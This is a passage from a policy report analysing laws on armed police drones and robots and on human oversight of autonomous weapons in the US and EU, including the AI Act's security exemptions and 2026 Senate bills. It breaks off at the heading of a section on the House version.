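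There is little evidence that the drones work. News4JAX reported that nobody had used them in a real school shooting. Marston said the company was working with the University of Florida on an independent study of how much faster drones reach a gunman than officers do. Faster arrival is important, but a study of speed will not show whether pepper spray stops someone from shooting or how often a pilot hits the wrong person. Marston also cited Ukrainian soldiers who told him they had lost only one drone to enemy fire in 600 missions. Those missions were in a war, and the drones did not have to avoid children in a school corridor.

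EFF objected that the company's online demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. It also asked what would happen if a gunman fired at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it. Matt Johnson, chair of Florida's Libertarian Party, worried that a drone might spray children by mistake. The company could test some of these risks with volunteers and training weapons, and publish the results, including failures.

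The program is still expanding. EFF wrote in June 2026 that the company would run a pilot in Georgia that fall as well as in Florida. Marston said installations were under way in four Texas school districts and a university.

In May 2025 Representative Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican and former sheriff, introduced a milder proposal in Congress, a bill for an FAA program to test "deescalation" drones against active shooters. The drones could carry speakers, strobe lights, sound emitters and targeting sensors, according to *Congress Targets Active Shooter Situations with New Deescalation Drone Bill* (McNabb, 2025). The bill reaffirms Section 363 and forbids weapons as existing law defines them. But the program would also review nonlethal weapons that police could attach to drones, so it could lead to drones with pepper spray later.

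### Massachusetts and other states

Massachusetts came closest to passing a ban like the one California's governor had vetoed. On May 20, 2026, its House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 to ban armed robots and drones, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's notice *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* covers lethal and less-lethal weapons and sets a prison term of at least 18 months. It also lets injured people sue and recover their lawyers' fees, which neither the Illinois act nor AB 2681 expressly allowed.

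The bill allows police to use armed robots against explosives, or to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A robot could break down a door during a hostage crisis, but it could not shoot or spray the hostage-taker. Police would have to file quarterly reports listing every use, its target, and whether they had a warrant. News reports made the exception for police sound wider than it is. The Daily Hampshire Gazette wrote that police could still use armed robots for "bomb disposal or imminent threats".

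The bill also forbids anyone, "whether or not acting under color of law", to use a robot to physically restrain a person. That phrase covers police and other officials, so the bill would stop police from using an unarmed robot to pin someone down.

The Massachusetts bill exempts the state's National Guard completely. Neither the Posse Comitatus Act nor, apparently, the Pentagon's drone rules would stop a governor from sending Guard members with state-owned armed robots to a protest where the state police could not take their own. The exemption matters if the purpose of a ban is to keep a government from policing its population with only a few operators.

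Boston Dynamics was still seeking a law to back up its pledge in July 2025, when it testified for the Senate's version of the bill. On July 20, 2026, Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) called the bill the most advanced proposal of its kind. The bill was then before the Senate Ways and Means Committee, and the legislature's formal session was due to end on July 31.

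Bills in other states differed on whether a ban on arming robots should apply to police. One New York bill would have barred only civilians from arming robots, while a Montana bill would have barred everyone, including local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, described a broader New York proposal that would have banned armed police robots and unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury". Read literally, that could include a robot heavy enough to injure someone by accident.

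In 2026 New York enacted a drone law as part of its budget. The law makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly fly a drone fitted to drop, spray or shoot something in a way that creates a substantial risk of injury. But it exempts government employees, and people acting for state or local government, when they act consistently with their duties. The New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Unlawful Use of a Drone and Law Enforcement Drone Mitigation Authority* (2026) explains these provisions to the association's members. An officer who sprayed a crowd from a drone on a supervisor's orders would probably be exempt.

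Police1's summary of Ohio's House Bill 251, the 2026 law on drone searches, mentions no rule on weapons.

Whether a ban covers school drones depends on whom it applies to. The Illinois act applies to police agencies, so it would not stop a school from hiring Campus Guardian Angel. The Massachusetts bill would, because it applies to any person. That bill lets the attorney general grant waivers for "educational" purposes, but guarding a school is not education in the ordinary sense.

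| Measure | Status | Police drone with pepper spray | Police ground robot with pepper spray | Company's pepper-spray drones in a public school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (2023) | In force | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| California AB 2681 (2024) | Vetoed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| California SB 93 (2025) | Died in committee | Not banned | Not banned | Unclear, since the company might count as the school's agent |
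| Massachusetts H.5444 (2026) | Passed the House | Banned | Banned | Banned without a waiver |
| New York drone law (2026) | In force | Probably not banned | Not banned | Probably not banned |

### Police power to bring down drones

While these bills stalled, police gained authority to use force against other people's drones. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so an officer who shot one down could be committing a federal crime, and for years only certain federal agencies could lawfully do it. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defense law. It lets state and local police disable drones if the officers complete federal training, use approved equipment and face a credible threat. Police must report each time they disable a drone to the Department of Homeland Security within 48 hours, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026).

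Under New York's 2026 law, officers may jam or take over a drone if they reasonably suspect that someone is flying it dangerously or in a prohibited place. To damage or destroy it, they need probable cause, a higher standard, and reason to think that gentler methods have failed or would fail. The State Police must write rules that favor the least destructive method. Louisiana also passed a law that lets state and local authorities disable threatening drones, as KPEL's *Louisiana Governor Authorizes Local Law Enforcement to Disable Drones* reported.

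The New York City Police Department has created a permanent counter-drone unit and bought $6.5 million of equipment, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NYPD Stands Up Permanent Counter-Drone Unit Under Safer Skies Act*.

These laws meet a real need, because someone can use a drone to bomb a crowd. The Massachusetts sponsors cited an Arizona teenager who had planned to do so at a pride parade. But the laws' conditions concern force against a machine. New York's law allows officers to disable a drone only with suspicion, training and restraint, and requires them to report it promptly. The same law exempts officers from its new crime of flying a drone that sprays people.

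The new authority could also affect who records a protest. New York's prohibited places, where a drone needs permission to fly, include the area within 500 feet of a "large public gathering". The law exempts journalists who comply with other laws and fly safely, but an officer may not know who is flying a small drone overhead. If the officer disables it, the only aerial video of what happens next may come from police drones, which the law gives protesters no matching right to bring down.

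### EFF's demands and the police reply

EFF wants a broader ban than any state has enacted. In June 2026 it argued that San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots was not enough, and that an effective policy must cover both drones and ground robots and prohibit all bodily harm, including harm from less-lethal weapons and from "kinetic strikes" such as ramming. EFF also said that cities and states should not buy armed machines and should restrict multi-purpose ones to keep them from causing harm. Guariglia renewed the call for legislation on November 30.

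The demand about multi-purpose machines is the most useful addition because a ban on attaching weapons does not clearly stop a pilot from hitting someone with an ordinary camera drone, which is the last step in the Florida program. A ban on causing harm would cover that use and still let deputies pull a knife from a suspect's hand with a magnet.

The ban on buying armed machines makes it harder for a department to use an armed drone first and defend the decision later, because a department that doesn't already own one probably cannot buy it in time for an emergency. AB 2681 would have had much the same effect by outlawing the sale.

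The California police chiefs made the best available reply to EFF in their letter about AB 2681. A complete ban would sometimes require an officer to approach an armed person when a machine could have gone instead, and the officer or the suspect might die as a result. EFF answers that police would not limit the machines to such emergencies. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a legislature can write an exception for barricaded gunmen that police will not extend to protests.

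Illinois police have had to work without armed drones since 2023, so their experience could show whether police need armed aircraft. If the ban had endangered officers, police groups could point to particular standoffs there. But the state's experience could not show what would happen under EFF's complete ban, because Illinois police can still send a ground robot with tear gas to a barricaded suspect, which is the use Newsom defended.

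## Security exemptions in artificial-intelligence laws, 2024 to 2026

Besides the state bans on armed drones and robots, governments have passed general laws on artificial intelligence, which mostly regulate software according to its use. These laws could apply to a patrol robot that relies on software to recognize faces or pick out people with guns, but many contain a security exemption, a clause that excludes military, national-security or police uses.

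The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, entered into force on August 1, 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, including some by police and border agencies.

### The purpose test in Article 2(3)

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organization is involved, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because the exemption depends on the system's purpose, it covers a private contractor's national security work but not an army's police work. The Pentagon's drone rules depend instead on who operates the aircraft.

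The Act's definition of law enforcement, as published by the Council of the European Union, supports this reading because it covers any body that national law entrusts with public powers to prevent crime or threats to public security. Soldiers with legal authority to police a riot seem to qualify.

Under Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the Act applies to a military system when an agency uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The agency must then make sure that the system complies. The Act stops applying to a system sold to police when someone uses it for national security. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

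### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU AI Act's main rule on human control, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it.

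Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to approve each use of force. A robot that fired unless its supervisor pressed "stop" could satisfy the article, even if the supervisor had only a second to react.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If a police robot picked out a wanted man in a crowd, two people would have to confirm his identity before officers arrested him or the robot used force because of the match. They would not have to decide whether he was dangerous, and the rule would not apply if the robot reacted to a knife in his hand without identifying him.

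Police, border, migration and asylum agencies are also exempt from the two-person rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Although a police chief cannot waive the rule alone, a national legislature can remove it for the agencies most likely to use force.

### A gap in the police list

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and using force is not on the Act's list of high-risk police uses. Statewatch's *Annex I* summarizes the five that are:

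- assessing who may become a victim of crime
- lie detection
- judging the reliability of evidence
- assessing who may commit a crime
- profiling people during investigations

Under the European Commission's guidance, *Law Enforcement*, software on a robot or drone that looks for weapons and armed people at a reported crime scene is not high-risk on that basis alone, though it could be if it also had biometric functions. The guidance also excludes software that detects raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone.

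Those examples are about informing officers, and the guidance does not discuss software connected to a gun. But because the list has no entry for the use of force, connecting the software to a gun would not obviously change the answer. A European police force might therefore have to provide human oversight for software that assesses a witness's credibility but not for software that shoots at someone with a raised arm. Other laws, including the European Convention on Human Rights, would still restrict the shooting.

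Product-safety law can also make a robot high-risk. In July 2026, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. The machinery law excludes weapons, so it may not cover an armed robot.

### Live face recognition

The closest the EU AI Act comes to banning police robots is a restriction on how their cameras are used. Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions.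 A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours.

Police therefore may not send a robot through a march to identify everyone who came. They have more freedom to search recorded video afterward. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must get authorization for a targeted search in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions.

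### When the rules apply

The July 2026 amendments delayed the rules on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 5 limits on live face recognition | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 14 for biometric, police and border systems on the high-risk list | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Article 14 for AI in products that remain directly under the Act | August 2, 2028 |
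| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

As of December 2026, no police force in the EU has to follow Article 14. Some will be able to wait much longer, because the amendments treat a system as old if its maker sold even one unit of the same model before the relevant date and has not significantly changed the design. A city could buy a new robot in 2029 and not have to meet the requirements until August 2030 if the model was first sold in 2027.

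### One robot and four buyers

Suppose that after 2027 a company sells the same armed patrol robot to four agencies in one EU country. The robot has wheels, a gun, and software that recognizes faces and weapons, and the company designed it after the new rules took effect.

| Buyer and use | Limits on live face recognition | Human oversight under Article 14 | Two people must confirm a match |
|---|---|---|---|
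| City police, on a street patrol | Yes | Yes, because of the face recognition | Yes, unless EU or national law lifts the rule |
| Border agency, at a crossing | Probably not | Yes | Yes, unless EU or national law lifts the rule |
| Army, guarding a base against attack | No | No | No |
| Intelligence service, on a national-security mission | No | No | No |
| City police, with a robot lent by the army | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless EU or national law lifts the rule |

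The limits on live face recognition do not apply to the border agency at the crossing because, under the Act's recitals, "publicly accessible" places should not include border control. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* introduces the four high-risk uses that the Act lists for border and migration work, one of which covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people. If the company removed the face recognition, the city police would probably have no duty under Article 14, but the border agency might still have one because its robot detects people.

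If the police borrowed the robot from the army, they would be responsible for making it comply, but they could hardly redesign a military machine or get access to its secret software. If it lacked the required controls, they would have to refuse it. That is a useful safeguard against passing military equipment to police in an emergency, but it works only if the robot's software is high-risk.

The company would have to comply with the Act despite its military customers, because Recital 24 covers makers that sell a system for both exempt and ordinary purposes. The army and intelligence service can still use the system as they like, so they might receive a robot with a good stop button but not be required to keep anyone near it.

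None of the five cases requires a person to approve a shot.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States signed it on September 5, 2024, the first day countries could sign, but signing alone does not bind a country to carry it out.

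Article 3 of the convention excludes national defense entirely. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* counted these exemptions among the convention's "legal loopholes".

The Council of Europe's official explanatory report (2024) states that the convention still covers ordinary police work, but adds a qualification for cases in which national-security interests are at stake. The report also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation. A government that described a protest as a threat to national security could therefore argue that the convention did not apply to the robots it sent there. It would still have to obey human-rights law that was already binding.

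Non-governmental organizations had tried to prevent this. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) based its position on the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member of the Council of Europe must ratify. That convention has no general exemption for national security. It allows governments to limit certain rights for security reasons, but a court can check whether each limit was necessary.

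The AI treaty may add little for EU countries. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) sets out a proposal for the EU to join the treaty and carry it out through the AI Act and other EU law. This would leave the gap in the Act's police list in place.

### American rules for security agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Presidents and the White House budget office have instead set rules for federal agencies, and a new administration can replace them.

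President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. A framework issued with it listed forbidden uses of AI in military and intelligence work. Agencies could not use AI to track or target people solely for exercising constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. The framework also forbade removing the human in the loop from actions critical to the President's decisions about using nuclear weapons. It had no such rule for ordinary guns, which remained under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

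President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The associated guidance includes the framework, so its list of forbidden uses no longer applies. The new memorandum has a shorter list, which bars security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

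The last item adds almost nothing, because it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful. The old rule on constitutional rights was more useful, because under it attending a march was never enough reason for an analyst to track someone. The new rule depends on surveillance law, which often permits watching people in public.

The new memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing someone to monitor them and correct them when necessary. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties, but the memorandum creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court.

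The memorandum also restricts suppliers whose promises might otherwise limit government use of AI. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. This turns the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic into general policy. It could extend well beyond the military, because the memorandum covers any agency that uses national-security systems or otherwise serves "a national security role".

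More detailed rules were due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. They included a policy on AI in national-security systems, a classified annex and, separately, an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Protesters cannot cite limits set in a classified rule, even if those limits bind officials.

Observers described the memorandum's direction differently. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought that it and an executive order of the same week showed a "more cautious, custodial stance". The two judgments are compatible, because Klare was contrasting the directives with the freedom the administration had earlier given technology companies, and a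 government can supervise companies more closely while loosening the limits on itself. On the use of AI against people inside the country, EPIC's reading fits the text better.

### Civilian agencies and the weapon exception

Civilian federal agencies instead follow the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes many police uses and robots whose movements could seriously injure people. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical work.

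These rules do not cover national-security systems, a term whose legal definition is not limited to the military. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the definition as including federal information systems involving "equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapon system".

That could produce a perverse result at the border, where arming the patrol robot could release it from the civilian requirement of human oversight. The budget office's rules would apply if U.S. Customs and Border Protection bought the robot without its gun, but if it bought the robot with the gun, the agency could argue that the software was part of a weapon and therefore belonged under the national-security rules. A court or the budget office might reject such a literal reading, since Congress wrote the definition for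 information security. Amending the memorandum to cover every armed machine used for law enforcement would settle the matter.

An American city police department is outside both sets of rules, which bind only federal agencies.

### State AI laws

State AI laws do little to fill that gap, because most of them regulate companies. Colorado's 2024 law, as first enacted, covered decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempted work under Defense Department contracts, including building targeting software, unless the AI system helped make decisions about employment or housing.

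California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so developers do not have to consider a federal agency lawfully using their models to attack people.

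Texas took a different approach in 2025 by applying part of its AI law to state and local government. The law bars officials from using AI for social scoring (rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics) and limits their use of biometric identification. It has no rule on when a police machine may use force. The Illinois ban on armed police drones restrains police weapons more than any of these three laws, though it never mentions artificial intelligence.

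### Arguments over the exemptions

Supporters of the European exemption have a strong legal argument. The EU has only the powers that its members gave it by treaty, and under the Treaty on European Union national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each country. Recital 24 adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI that soldiers use to apply lethal force. This reasoning works well for war but less well for security operations at home, because the law of war does not apply to an ordinary riot.

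Another reason for the exemptions is secrecy. An intelligence service that had to register its systems and explain them to a product regulator might reveal what it can and cannot detect. But under the AI Act, police already register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and security services could do the same. Supporters of the exemptions can also point out that many countries have special courts or parliamentary committees that oversee these services and understand their work better than a consumer product regulator would. The quality of that oversight varies by country, and a committee that reviews surveillance may have no experience with armed robots.

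The main objection is that governments decide for themselves what counts as national security. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction matters because the Act exempts national security but covers public security. A violent protest outside a parliament could plausibly be either. The Act lets an agency rely on the exemption without asking anyone, so a regulator might never find out.

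Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. Under those rulings, EU law can still apply when a government pursues national security by imposing duties on private companies, whereas the AI Act exempts national-security work no matter who does it. If the court followed its earlier rulings, an intelligence service that ran its own robots would stay exempt, but a government that ordered a shopping center's security company to run them might not.

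The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) gives judges another way to limit the exemption. If police and an intelligence service shared a robot at a protest, and officers used its video to make arrests, the government would struggle to show that the robot's only purpose was national security. American judges have already rejected such labels, as the Ninth Circuit did with the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles.

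## The Pentagon's human-judgment rule and the 2026 attempt to make it law

General AI laws mostly leave military weapons to the military's own rules. The main U.S. rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, while several senators were trying to make its central requirement law.

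### What the directive requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's revised directive, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and judgment over the use of force need not mean judgment about each shot. A commander who chooses an area, a time and a kind of target, and then releases a weapon that finds the targets itself, could plausibly claim to have met the standard.

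The rest of the directive supports that reading. It explains how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack. The directive also does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

The directive requires the military to test each weapon under realistic conditions. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. But designers only have to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive measures unacceptable harm to bystanders partly by the law of war, which is looser than the law on police force.

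The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* contained one rule that came closer to keeping a human in the loop. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing new targets by itself after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits that rule and treats a weapon that can do this as autonomous, so senior officials can approve it.

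### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check, among other things, whether the weapon allows human judgment, whether its design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it.

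Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, again by attacking objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming its electronics

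None of these exceptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an "urgent military need". The 2012 version did not let the Deputy Secretary waive the legal part of the review. The 2023 version drops that restriction, but a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to conduct a legal review, and the waiver does not cover that requirement. A weapon that skipped the senior review would also still have to meet the human-judgment standard, but the three officials would not have checked that it did.

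The Pentagon described the 2023 revision as modest. In an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". The Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying how to get them through the review. Both accounts can be right, since a clearer procedure makes approval easier to get even if the core of the directive stays the same.

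Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. After the revision, the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

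Congress has since asked for more information about waivers. A section of the fiscal 2026 defense act, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". It amends an earlier provision on lethal autonomous weapons, so Congress might not be told about a waiver for a less-lethal weapon.

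### Robots at a courthouse

The directive has no clause on using weapons inside the United States. It applies to the whole Defense Department wherever the department operates, and it covers "lethal or non-lethal" force.

Suppose the Army wanted to guard a federal courthouse during a protest with ground robots that detect people climbing the fence and pepper-spray them without an operator's approval. The robots would count as autonomous weapons under the directive, even though pepper spray is less-lethal. They would need the senior review because they target people. The legal review would have to cover domestic law, including the Posse Comitatus Act's limits on soldiers acting as police. If the officials approved, the Army could deploy the robots, and the commander who set the hours and marked the fence line might have supplied all the human judgment the directive requires.

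Approval to use a weapon in a war zone would not automatically cover its use at an American courthouse. A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its intended mission, surroundings or targets differ enough from what officials approved, and commanders must use weapons in line with that approval. This is the directive's best protection for Americans at home, although it was probably written with foreign battlefields in mind. But the Deputy Secretary could waive the new review for an urgent military need, and the directive does not specify whether a riot can qualify as one.

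If the Army used drones instead of ground robots, it would also be subject to the ban on using armed drones to support civil authorities. That ban prohibits more than Directive 3000.09 because it applies no matter how much judgment a commander exercises.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed machines, so it does not restrict drones that only watch a crowd. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, a category that probably includes explosive drones like those in Haiti.

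### The order to rewrite it

Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The new version must help the military adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to keep the human-judgment standard. It mentions human oversight only once, where it criticizes America's competitors for disregarding it.

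*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, opens with the observation that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That arrangement can work when a subordinate misuses a weapon, but it offers less protection when the order to use the weapon on a crowd comes from the top of the chain.

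A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, keep adversaries from manipulating the weapons, and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, but none of his six questions concerned civilians in the United States.

The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. If it has, the wording of the human-judgment standard may have changed. Meanwhile, by December 2 the department had set near-term deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

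### Slotkin's bill

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a lasting rule has to come from Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026, soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over similar limits.

Descriptions of the bill differ on how much a human must do. According to a 2026 press release from Senator Slotkin's office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, it would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", which sounds like a human in the loop. In a summary from the same office, *AI Guardrails Act*, humans set the "left and right parameters" of lethal force, which a commander could do hours before an attack. The bill's text, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, forbids killing "without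 appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". This adds supervision to the directive's standard but does not clearly require a person to authorize each shot.

The bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive the limit on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions strict because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

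Slotkin's limit on weapons covers killing, so it would not stop the robots at the courthouse, whose pepper spray is not meant to kill. Her limit on surveillance might matter more to protesters, because it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on people or groups in the United States without a legal reason. Her office's summary ties this to existing protections against monitoring people solely because they speak or assemble. Biden's rules for security agencies contained a similar limit until Trump rescinded them. The bill would restore some of that protection in a law that a later President could not simply withdraw.

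### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a stricter bill on June 2. It covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Each would need a designated human decision-maker with documented authority and the practical ability to override or stop the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). The power to stop a weapon is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, despite the article's title.

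The bill's strength is its procedure for exceptions. It would prohibit most fully autonomous weapons unless Congress passed a joint resolution naming the system. Members would have to vote in public before the military deployed the weapon, much as California's city councils must vote on military equipment for police. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred this kind of vote to a waiver for weapons that could kill civilians with little human intervention.

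The courthouse robots might still be exempt from the ban. Small Wars Journal lists an exception for "non-lethal non-kinetic applications", and the Army could argue that pepper spray qualifies because it works chemically, not by impact. On this reading, rubber bullets would need a vote in Congress because they work by impact. Responsible Statecraft describes the exception more broadly, as covering non-lethal systems in general. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar exception only for force against equipment. If Gillibrand's bill does not include that restriction, it is less strict than the directive on pepper spray, though much stricter on guns.

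Another part of the bill could rule out the robots anyway. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, this part would set a Pentagon policy that AI may support but not replace human judgment in decisions about force, detention and domestic surveillance. A robot that decided whom to spray would seem to violate that policy. Detention is a large part of police work, so this clause fits domestic operations better than anything in the directive.

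The main practical objection to the bill is that human judgment is too slow. *Small Wars Journal* cites a report in *The Economist* that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from handling 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope". A commander who wants that capacity will resist a rule that requires a person to keep up with the system. The objection is weaker at a courthouse, where soldiers have more time to consider each person.

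### What the Senate committee adopted

On June 8, two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill that left more room for autonomous weapons. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of it, along with parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, for the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The committee finished the draft on June 10, according to Liang.

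The Senate draft repeats the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also gives these phrases some practical content. A weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
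- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

These duties are more concrete than the directive's standard, but they describe a human on the loop. The courthouse robots could comply if a soldier was able to watch them and press a stop button. Operators must be *able* to supervise a weapon, but the duties do not clearly require anyone to be watching when it fires.

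A protester whom a robot sprayed without cause would benefit most from the duty to keep records. If a judge ordered the Army to produce the records, they could show whether the robot had mistaken a raised phone for an attempt to climb the fence. The repository would help less, because robots that sprayed peaceful protesters as their commanders intended would not have failed or behaved unexpectedly.

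O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) wrote in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from decisions to kill. That is partly right, because if the Senate text became law, Hegseth could not delete the human-judgment standard by revising the directive. But the standard already allows a weapon to select its own targets, so the law would preserve a human role without requiring a human decision before each attack.

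The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Enforcement would rely partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that the weapons worked as expected. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. In describing the legal requirements it sets for weapons, Liang mentions international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, but not the Constitution.

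The committee approved the whole defense bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

### The House version

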